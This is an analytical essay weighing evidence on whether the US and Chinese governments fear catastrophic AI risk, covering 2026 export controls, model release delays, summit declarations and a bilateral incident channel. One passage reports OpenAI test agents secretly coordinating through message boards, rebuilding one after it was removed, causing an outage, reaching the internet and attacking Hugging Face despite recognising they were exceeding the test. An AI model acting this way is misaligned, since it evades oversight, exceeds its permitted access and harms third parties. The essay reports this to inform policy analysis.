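Officials soon went much further than the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5, the version for general use, returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

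The administration's stated fear was that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards. A senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). But the government may have had other motives. A ban on foreign users is consistent with ordinary rivalry between countries. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Amodei had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, too (Bove 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). These disputes may have made officials readier to punish Anthropic than another company.

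In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. The two earlier motives explain this request less well, because the White House had no comparable quarrel with OpenAI and the limit applied to Americans as well as foreigners. OpenAI agreed, but said it didn't want such a process to become the long-term default.

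CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" after its discussions with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

The government may not have caused all of that delay. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI already planned two more weeks of human testing before the full launch. The company also judged that the model fell short of its "critical" threshold for hacking. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, the model found the beginnings of an attack but didn't produce a working one.

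When Axios reported that OpenAI had a "green light", a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". That denial makes the episode better evidence of worry, because a government that restrains a company to look responsible wants people to notice. This one made its request privately and then played down its role. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, calls the result an informal licensing regime without consistent rules. His objection to the policy is a good one, since a company can't appeal against unpublished criteria. But the regime also shows how far officials had moved from what the president had signed that same month.

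Suppose an administration worried about AI-enabled hacking had a 40% chance of making such a request, and an unworried one had a 10% chance. The request would then raise the probability that the administration was worried about hacking from 50% to 80%. It gives almost no evidence about whether officials fear engineered pathogens or loss of control.

### The framework finished in August

Officials met the order's 1 August deadline for the voluntary testing framework and briefed the major companies privately on 4 August. But *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House wouldn't disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it. There is therefore no public list of the developers taking part. Anthropic had promised on 30 June to give federal authorities its frontier models before release, and OpenAI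 had already done so with GPT-5.6. Both delays described above came before the framework existed.

OpenAI chose the next prominent delay itself. On 7 August it said that a model called Astra might be its first to reach the "critical" level for hacking, and that a safe release would take longer. By then the company was investigating how its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, OpenAI's researchers found that agents in separate tests had been leaving messages to help one another since May. On 4 July the agents' changes to an internal system caused an outage. OpenAI removed their message board, but the agents built another within days and went on to reach the internet. Records of their reasoning suggest that some recognised they were going beyond the test.

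A review of hacking skill could have shown that such agents were able to attack a company, but not necessarily that they would do so without instructions, which is the behavior that resembles loss of control. The White House finished the framework only weeks after the attack, and the Center for AI Safety still describes it as a review of cyber capabilities.

The administration came closer to addressing the problem on 29 September, when six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed its Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They promised internal controls to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models, independent audits, and a board-level committee to review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding'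 safety commitments*. The agreement is some evidence that his officials had noticed the summer's incidents, but the government gave up nothing to get it.

### Why Beijing allowed open releases

While the White House was still debating how to release Fable 5, the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) published the weights of GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that the model could match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work. DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 also came out as open-weight models in 2026.

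Webster (2026), who edits DigiChina at Stanford, argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could have stopped any of these releases, so its officials can't have considered the risk unacceptable. Webster also gives reasons why they might want open models. The releases spread Chinese technology around the world, help start-ups attract investors and undercut expensive American services. They also suit companies that lack the chips to serve millions of users while training their next model.

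He doubts that fear of dissidents will end the policy, because the government already checks identities and monitors communication online. A serious cyberattack or a demonstration that a model could help make a pathogen might end it. Even then, Beijing could still let developers release model weights but require them to filter training data or strengthen refusals.

Webster also explains why Chinese officials might wait even if they are worried. Chinese models trail American ones by roughly six months, so Americans will probably meet any new danger first, and Beijing can watch what happens before deciding on its own companies' next releases. China's permissiveness is therefore weaker evidence of indifference than it seems. But waiting works only if the danger becomes visible before a Chinese company publishes a model that shares it, because Beijing can't recall the copies.

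China's government did consider restricting its companies' AI models. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, Reuters reported on 8 July that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The talks began in June and also involved the state economic planner, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from light registration of basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The Jamestown Foundation, another Washington research group, thinks Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" of open-weight models.

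By late October China had new export controls on AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* judged in a 29 October brief that the controls didn't mean the end of open-weight releases.

A Chinese limit on foreign access is ambiguous evidence of worry, as Commerce's ban on foreign users was, because a government might want to keep dangerous tools from criminals or valuable technology from rivals. A Chinese rule would be better evidence if it restricted models because they were good at hacking or biology, and if it also applied to releases inside China.

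### GLM-5.3 and the question of a state role

The closest Chinese parallel to GPT-5.6 came on 14 August, when Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, a model trained specifically to find software vulnerabilities. Zhipu said it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks while it strengthened safety controls. Until then, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. It beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the main version of OpenAI's model. On ExploitBench, which measures the harder skill of turning flaws into attacks, it trailed only those two among the models Zhipu tested.

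No public evidence shows that the Chinese state had any part in the delay, so Zhipu should get the credit, but Beijing's role remains an open question. Axios and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* both present the delay as the company's decision, and the latter says that Zhipu "opted" for it. Zhipu had commercial reasons for a careful launch, since it was presenting the model as a tool for defenders. But the Commerce Ministry had called in Zhipu and other companies that summer, and an official could have suggested a delay without anyone reporting it. The American press, and then OpenAI itself, revealed Washington's request to OpenAI, but a similar request in China would be much less likely to become public.

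| Model | What happened in 2026 | Who is known to have decided |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Offline from 12 June to 1 July | US government banned foreign users; Anthropic suspended it for all |
| GPT-5.6 | Limited launch for 13 days | OpenAI, at the White House's request |
| Astra | Release delayed in August | OpenAI |
| GLM-5.2 | Weights published in June | Zhipu, with Beijing's tolerance |
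| Kimi K3 | Weights published | Moonshot, with Beijing's tolerance |
| GLM-5.3 | Weights delayed by two weeks from 14 August | Zhipu; no known state role |

GLM-5.3 is a fairer test of Beijing's concern than the earlier releases because, by Zhipu's own figures, it was close to the American models that had alarmed Washington. If a Chinese government worried about AI-enabled hacking would have left the release to the company 60% of the time, and an unworried one 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.67, which lowers the probability that Beijing was worried about hacking from 50% to 40%. The 60% figure allows for the possibility that a worried government trusted Zhipu's precautions or made its wishes known in private.

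Washington hadn't faced quite the same choice, because the leading American models were closed and their makers could still change or withdraw them. Its framework at first exempted open models, and Meta was planning to publish the weights of its new Muse Spark 1.2. But in mid-August, *WIRED* reported that the White House planned to extend the framework to open models once they reached the frontier. So both governments were reconsidering open weights that summer. Britain's AI Security Institute had found that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months in 2025. At that pace, limiting a closed American model gives defenders a few months to prepare before open models catch up.

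### What Concordia AI's risk monitor adds

Chinese officials could learn from a non-American source, Concordia AI, that models were becoming more dangerous. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests models independently of their developers and gives them risk indices for cyber offence, biological risk, chemical risk and loss of control. In an earlier edition of its findings, the highest index had risen over a year by 31% for cyber offence and 38% for biological risk. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating.

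Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July at the Shanghai conference that Xi had opened two days before. The platform's 12 August update reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the jump from percentage increases to multiples could come from changes in the new version, so the two sets of figures may not be comparable.

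Concordia AI's results weaken the excuse that Beijing might not have known about the danger, although Concordia AI isn't part of the government and its results don't show what any official believes. The update came out two days before Zhipu announced GLM-5.3. An official who had read the update would have had a current warning, from a Chinese organisation, about the kind of skill Zhipu was advertising.

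### Two refusals to slow down

In September, Amodei called for slower development of frontier AI, and other developers supported some form of pacing. China's Foreign Ministry responded by complaining about "fearmongering". Trump refused to apply "brakes" while America was leading, then posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

Trump's refusal is somewhat stronger evidence against worry than China's is. A slowdown that bound both countries equally would preserve the gap between them, which suits the country in front. A Chinese official could be frightened of AI and still object to a deal that kept China six months behind, and the experts quoted in the *Global Times* suspected that American supporters of a slowdown wanted to contain China. A frightened American president would have less reason to refuse a joint slowdown. He could fairly worry that China would cheat, but the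 reason Trump gave was America's lead.

The ministry's word "fearmongering" is more damaging to Beijing than its refusal, because it implies that the danger is exaggerated, much as Trump's "hoax" does. A spokesman who wanted only to protect China's chance to catch up could have called a slowdown unfair. Yet both governments also endorsed voluntary safety measures that month, neither of which included a call for slower development. TC260 published version 3.0 of its Framework, which includes passages on deceptive models, on 14 September, and the White House announced its Joint Commitment on 29 September.

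### Chips, money and speed

Export controls on advanced chips are the most expensive AI policy that people cite as a sign of American concern. They probably slow the development of powerful models in China, but rivalry with China explains them almost as well as fear of AI does. Suppose a US government that sees China as a rival would impose chip controls 90% of the time if it also feared AI, and 85% if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.06, so a reader who thought there was a 50% chance that the government feared AI would move only to 51% on seeing the controls. Without the rivalry, the controls would be much stronger evidence of fear, because there would be few other reasons to impose them.

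Supporters of the controls often justify them on competitive grounds. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes reinforcing them as the most effective way for the United States to "stay ahead". It reports conversations with AI researchers in China, nearly all of whom complained about a shortage of computing power. This shortage isn't evidence of Chinese restraint either, because Washington imposed it and China didn't choose to give up the computing power.

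After Moonshot released Kimi K3, American officials also talked of restricting Chinese models. They accused Moonshot of training the model on the output of Anthropic's Fable 5, which the company denied. "Open source is not open season on American IP," said Bessent. Just Security calls the accusation technically weak. Even if it were true, the complaint would be about theft, and a government could make the same complaint about a harmless model. A ban on Kimi K3 because it helped with cyberattacks would have been better evidence of worry.

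Both governments are pushing for more AI, the US through its Action Plan and China through AI Plus. China also aims to finance its AI and chip companies through its stock and bond markets. The Center for AI Safety puts those markets at about $28 trillion in total, though only a small part of that could go to AI.

China has accepted some delay in deploying AI. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, calls China's AI rules the most burdensome in the world over the past four years. After the 2023 rules on generative AI took effect, some companies waited several months for approval, and others gave up on chatbots and turned to industrial uses. Even so, Chinese developers largely caught up with American ones, which Sheehan takes as evidence that a country can regulate AI and still compete. This record also weakens Trump's reason for rejecting a 90-day voluntary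 review.

Those Chinese delays lasted much longer than the 13 days that OpenAI waited, and they show that Beijing will hold up its own industry for a purpose it cares about. In 2023, that purpose was mainly to control what chatbots told the public. Washington imposed the shorter delay on OpenAI because officials feared what people could do with the model.

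## How has each government behaved in international talks on AI risk?

Trump rejects global rules on AI, while China calls for them and has founded an international AI organisation. But the US proposed the most concrete measure the two governments have agreed on. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent suggested that the two countries warn each other about serious AI incidents.

Governments can sign most declarations without giving anything up, so a signature usually provides almost no evidence of how worried a government is. A refusal to sign is stronger evidence if the text names a catastrophic risk, and so is an offer that the other side didn't demand.

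### Summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The US sent Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, and China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology. Both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed that officials should help test new models before release. China wasn't in that group, but it may not have had the chance to join.

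China's clearest refusal came at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Ministers there agreed to work on thresholds beyond which a model would pose severe risks, such as by helping people obtain chemical or biological weapons or by evading human oversight. The United States signed, but China didn't, though it took part in the ministers' session. Four months later TC260 wrote about both dangers in the first version of its Framework, so China probably didn't refuse because it doubted that they exist. It may have disliked joining a process that America and its allies had designed.

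In Paris in February 2025, China signed the summit statement and the United States refused, a reversal of their earlier positions. But the statement was mostly about making AI inclusive and sustainable, and Britain also refused to sign it, despite having one of the world's most active government programmes for testing dangerous models. The US refusal is therefore weak evidence of Washington's view of catastrophic risk, and Vance's speech at the summit is better evidence. A year later, in New Delhi, both countries endorsed a general call for secure and trustworthy AI, but Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI at the same summit.

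A separate series of summits deals with military AI. The table covers both series.

| Summit | Danger named in the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague (military), February 2023 | General military risks | Signed | Signed |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Catastrophic harm from frontier models | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Weapons; evasion of human oversight | Signed | Attended, didn't sign |
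| Seoul (military), September 2024 | Spread of weapons of mass destruction | Signed | Didn't sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | No specific catastrophe | Refused | Signed |
| A Coruña (military), February 2026 | General military risks | Didn't sign | Didn't sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | No specific catastrophe | Signed | Signed |

The United States signed all three texts that name a catastrophic danger, and China signed one. But all three date from Biden's presidency, so they are much better evidence about his officials than about Trump's. China's leadership hasn't changed since then, so its two refusals are harder to dismiss as outdated.

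### China's initiatives and the new organisation in Shanghai

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It asks countries to keep AI under human control, test it according to its level of risk and stop terrorists from misusing it. It also objects to exclusive groups of countries and to obstructing other countries' AI development, which are common Chinese complaints about American policy. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes two other constant demands, that the UN should play the central role and that rules should rest on "broad consensus". Broad consensus takes a long time to reach, so requiring it helps a country that wants to look cooperative without accepting limits soon.

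In July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan. Most of its 13 points are about spreading AI, through computing infrastructure, shared data and help for developing countries. The point on safety calls for risk testing, sharing information about threats and emergency response, but it doesn't single out engineered pathogens or runaway models. The initiative and this plan are about as specific as the Five-Year Plan, though they are written for a foreign audience.

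China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026. Roytburg counts 29 members, none of them a major Western democracy. Asia Times reports partnerships with 28 nations, perhaps because it leaves out China itself. Beijing presented the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI that a few American companies would otherwise dominate. A government with no fear of AI would still have good reasons to found such a body, since it wins friends and customers. The organisation's existence is therefore almost no evidence that Beijing worries about catastrophe, unless it starts asking members to test models or report accidents.

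The United States has objected more to UN bodies than to discussing AI risk. In 2024 it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on safe AI, which China supported, and it supported a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI. In February 2026 it was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the UN's new scientific panel on AI, which its delegate called an overreach of the UN's mandate. The administration objects to UN authority on many subjects, so it might have voted this way even if it were worried about AI. If it were very worried, though, it would probably have wanted the panel's scientific advice.

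On 23 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face addressed the UN Security Council. Roytburg reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to check one another's compliance, and after that a global alert system. Pakistan, a founding member of the Chinese-led organisation, warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", a remark aimed at American chip controls.

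The Chinese and American leaders met the next day, and neither government announced a ban or a system of checks afterwards. They could hardly have negotiated checks overnight, but they could easily have issued a joint statement against AI-made biological weapons, since both countries already belong to the treaty that bans such weapons. The lack of a statement is mild evidence that neither government treated the danger as urgent.

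### Geneva, May 2024

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call the meeting a mismatch in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led an American team of technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The talks drifted into politics and trade.

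According to Geopolitechs, the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Agencies that deal with AI took part in supporting roles: the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state economic planner and the CAC. Geopolitechs concludes that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady its relations with Washington, much as it had used talks on climate change. The American side treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

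China's choice to put diplomats in charge of its side of the 2024 talks is one of the better pieces of evidence that Washington was more worried than Beijing that year. Sending diplomats suggests that a government mainly wants better relations, since one that wanted to learn about a danger would send people who understand it. But if Beijing feared American motives, it could have put diplomats in charge to protect itself, even if its engineers were alarmed.

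The two governments issued no joint statement, but each gave a public account of the talks. The US government called them "candid and constructive" and said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese government called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and said it had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

A second round seemed likely that August, when Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, met Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. China's press release on their talks pointed to another AI dialogue, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. The second round took two more years to happen, and Beijing can't be blamed for all of that delay, because the second Trump administration showed little interest in restarting the talks and concentrated on chips.

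### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Biden and Xi last met as presidents in Lima in November 2024. The White House announced that they had affirmed the need to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time leaders of the two countries had said this together.

The commitment addresses the risk that a machine could start a nuclear war by mistake. But MacCarthy and Schonander point out that it wasn't a formal agreement and neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. Each already thought the policy sensible, so neither president gave anything up, and they negotiated only when and where to announce it. The statement also doesn't cover AI that only advises the person who decides, even though a commander with six minutes to respond to an on-screen attack warning may have little real control over the decision.

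Chinese specialists still treat the statement as something to build on. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University has proposed extending it to other nuclear powers and agreeing on more detailed limits, because he thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects his and other scholars' proposals and warns that they aren't official policy.

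### What the Beijing summit agreed in May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. On 19 May China's Foreign Ministry said the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit, dated 17 May, covers Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths, but doesn't mention AI.

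The American government cared about AI even though the White House fact sheet, unlike the Chinese ministry's text, didn't mention it. Bessent called the planned AI talks one of the three most important achievements of the visit. He wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals, whereas the ministry spoke only of promoting AI's development and improving its governance. The White House may have left AI out because the fact sheet was meant to advertise deals for American workers and farmers, or because Trump was wary of guardrails. He told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to agree on guardrails with a competitor, and then that he wanted some.

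Mythos gave Beijing a practical reason to talk. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's forum on the summit that Chinese officials first dismissed the model's abilities as American hype or a pretext for keeping it from China. They then began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, deny them to Chinese defenders and leave China's telecoms and logistics networks exposed. This is real concern about AI, but much of it is about what Americans might do with the technology and would fade if Chinese companies had equally good tools.

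Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began on 20 September, about eighteen weeks after the summit. Neither government explained why. The delay suggests that neither saw the matter as an emergency, even after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

### The incident channel

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, both economic officials, led the September meeting at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. The AI talks were part of wider consultations on trade, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Specialists may have attended, but by the standard applied to Geneva, neither government's choice of leader suggests that it was determined to learn how AI models fail.

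Still, the American proposal was useful. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign power grid by accident looks much like a deliberate attack, and a warning from its home government could prevent retaliation. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes Sun's argument that the two sides can set up such a system before they trust each other, as long as they accept that they share weaknesses. He wants named contacts, a scale for classifying incidents and emergency procedures.

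The leaders adopted the idea days later. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a channel for "AI-related incidents" and a further round of talks in November. The White House announced the same things as an "SI Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", and said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese government's text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints beside the American one, uses "AI" throughout. Either Beijing hadn't agreed to the new name or it had agreed only to let Americans use it.

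By November, little was public about how the channel would work. In September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Washington also can't warn Beijing about an accident that a company has kept to itself, and no federal law requires developers to report incidents.

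Earlier hotlines have a poor record. Lim and Kok recall that American officials couldn't reach Chinese officials in 1999 after American planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has tended to treat answering the phone as a favour, so there is reason to wait for the first real alert before giving either side much credit.

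The proposal is still evidence of concern in Washington, because Bessent made it voluntarily and it is at odds with the president's speeches. If American officials had a 50% chance of proposing a channel when worried about serious AI incidents and a 25% chance when not, the likelihood ratio is 2, which raises the probability that they were worried from 50% to 67%. Accepting such an offer takes less conviction than making it, particularly during a state visit that both leaders wanted to go well. If a worried Chinese government had a 90% chance of accepting and an unworried one had a 75% chance, the ratio is 1.2, which raises the probability from 50% to only about 55%. Beijing may have floated similar ideas in private, in which case the gap between 67% and 55% is too large.

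On 10 November Bessent described a more ambitious agenda. He expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods would be better evidence of worry than the channel, because each side would have to show the other how it tests for dangerous abilities.

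### Reading the official accounts side by side

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Raised misuse of AI, including by China | Objected to American restrictions |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Fact sheet omits AI; Bessent speaks of non-state actors | Announces talks but names no risk |
| Washington, September 2026 | "SI" dialogue and incident channel | The same, called "AI" |
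| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent reports an understanding on military decisions | Xi asks for coordination on safety risks and human control |

China's official texts mention AI safety more consistently than America's, but when Americans do describe the talks, they usually say more about what could go wrong. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) called China's one-page statement on the September summit "light on details". The two countries' domestic documents on misuse show the same pattern, with the US less consistent but more specific.

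### What each side stood to gain

Easier access to American chips was one of Xi's main requests in September, which gives China a reason to appear responsible about how it would use them. China also presents its approach to developing countries as an alternative to America's, and the contrast is most persuasive when Xi talks about human control while Trump attacks "globalist" schemes.

Beijing's response to Amodei's call for slower AI development counts against the theory, held by some Americans, that China wants safety talks in order to slow the United States down. Limits on the most capable models would affect American companies first, so if slowing them were Beijing's main aim, it should have welcomed the call or at least tried to bargain over it. Instead, it complained of "fearmongering". Beijing did have reason to distrust the offer, because Amodei had also written that a Chinese lead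 would be a grave danger.

Washington's gains from talks are easier to overlook. If Beijing sent an alert, American intelligence agencies would learn something about Chinese models that they might not learn otherwise. Talks also reassure investors. Bessent, who is responsible for financial stability, was negotiating with He Lifeng to extend a trade truce, and might have proposed the channel partly to keep one bad incident from wrecking the truce. Asia Times reports a theory among Chinese commentators that Washington asked for talks because it feared losing the AI race. That theory fits badly with what Trump's officials, who believed they were well ahead, were saying in public.

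A government could have any of these motives and still be worried. "Both sides have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe," Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), though she added that competition makes strong joint action very difficult. But because governments may have these other motives, attending talks is weak evidence of worry. What they offer during the talks is better evidence, and so far neither government has offered to restrain a model.

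### Humans in military decisions

Bessent reported an understanding on military AI after the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November, but the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention it. In that account, Xi asks for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, which would include weapons but doesn't single them out. The September disagreement over "super intelligence" is a reason not to treat one government's account as proof of what the other accepted. Bessent probably didn't invent the conversation, though, since Beijing could easily have contradicted him and the idea fits China's published position.

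His wording also permits a lot. In the interview that AsiaOne carried, he said no "major military operation" should be launched without a human being involved. A general could order an offensive in which a thousand drones choose their own targets, and a human would still have been involved in launching it. The understanding would rule out an AI starting a war by itself, but it would rule out very little that either army is likely to want to do.

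Both militaries are building autonomous weapons. In 2023 the Pentagon began its Replicator programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years. It is now setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it aims to have operating by October 2027, according to an internal memo of 30 November 2026 described in DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require a person to approve each attack. China showed uncrewed combat aircraft and underwater drones at its military parade in September 2025, and its strategists write of "intelligentised" warfare. China publishes less than the Pentagon about who must approve an attack, so outsiders can't tell whether its rules are stricter.

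After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drawing up international rules for autonomous weapons and gave experts two years to write them. The conference ended two days after the Shenzhen meeting. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that the United States had wanted a five-year path to an agreement that wouldn't be legally binding. The United States therefore asked for a slower and weaker process in the same week that Bessent was praising human control. The conference decides by consensus, so neither the United States nor China blocked the decision.

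China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. This sounds stricter than the US position, but China defines the weapons it would ban very narrowly. They must be lethal, act without any human intervention, be impossible to switch off, kill indiscriminately and evolve by learning on their own. No sensible army would buy a weapon it couldn't switch off, so China could support such a ban without giving up any of its planned drones.

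## Are the doubts raised about China applied equally to the United States?

China gives up nothing by supporting a ban on weapons it would never build, and sceptics suspect that much of what its government says about AI safety also requires no sacrifice. Critics could make most of the same complaints about the US government, though a few depend on features of China's political system that the United States doesn't share.

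A doubt can apply to both governments and still count more heavily against one of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that putting growth first has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 as evidence that Washington is worried and 0.5 as evidence that Beijing is. A reader who began at even odds would then put the chance of worry at 44% for Washington and 33% for Beijing. Anyone who replies "America does that too" therefore also has to show that it is about as strong a reason to doubt that Washington is worried.

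### "Safety" as political control

The China Media Project has the best evidence that Chinese regulators use "safety" to mean political control. *Guided Intelligence*, its report for Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, examines sample test questions that appear to come from the committee behind the CAC's content standard. The only question that mentions biological weapons is about how someone could use online platforms to accuse a country, without evidence, of developing them. The drafters seem to have been more concerned with suppressing rumours about bioweapons than with preventing a model from explaining how to make them.

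In September 2026 a much more senior official, Chen Yixin, published a similar essay on six kinds of AI risk. Chen heads the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that one of the six was a threat to the political regime. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, by the American think tank SCSP (2026), says Chen began with hostile forces that use fake recordings and automated accounts to divide society, and warned that a convincing fake of a senior leader could cause unrest. He wanted stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring of risks and more Chinese technology. SCSP concludes that Chinese officials argue about how to balance speed with control, rather than with safety as Americans do. It also asks whose control Xi means when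 he promises "human control" of AI.

There are two good replies. Sheehan agrees that China's early AI rules protected its information controls, but points out that regulators have since used the same tools for labelling AI-generated content, restricting companion chatbots and, increasingly, managing agents. The second version of TC260's Framework also recommended "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Regulators already have keyword filters for forbidden opinions, so an emergency switch makes more sense as a precaution against a system that misbehaves than as a tool for censorship.

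A party that wants to control everything also has an unusually strong reason to fear an AI it can't control. But it may be too confident to feel that fear. In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and rounding up those responsible. That might work inside China, but it wouldn't recover a model that had copied itself to servers abroad. Trump has shown similar confidence in himself. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail America needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports.

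Washington has also narrowed what it means by safety. It removed the word from CAISI's name, and the NSA's benchmark covers only hacking. But unlike forbidden speech, the risks still on the American list (cyberattacks, pathogens and chemical weapons) are part of catastrophic misuse. The doubt therefore counts more against China on misuse, but about equally against both countries on loss of control, which neither the CAC's filing tests nor CAISI's published instructions cover.

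The China Media Project also argues that political control is itself a catastrophic risk, because AI can help an authoritarian government shape what people believe. Its researchers asked three Chinese chatbots in English to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two of the answers named no programmes and praised the government's work on preserving traditional culture. This harm may be serious, but a government that causes it on purpose isn't worried about it, so the argument doesn't help to settle whether China's government is worried about catastrophic AI risk.

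### Talk meant for foreigners

The Psychological Defence Agency report gives three reasons to think that TC260 wrote version 2.0 of its Framework partly for foreign readers. Version 2.0 was the first Chinese government document to mention AI's "catastrophic risks", which it didn't define. An expert commentary published with it mentioned gaining international trust so that Chinese AI could expand abroad. The Chinese text also lists a threat to "ideological security" that the English translation leaves out.

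In *_China_Chatbot_26*, Colville makes a similar case about the World AI Conference of July 2025. The *People's Daily* praised the conference in a column reserved for international affairs. On the day of Premier Li Qiang's speech, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a paper in English that tested Chinese and Western models for the same hazards, which didn't include politically sensitive answers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took the paper as a sign that China cared about the same risks he did.

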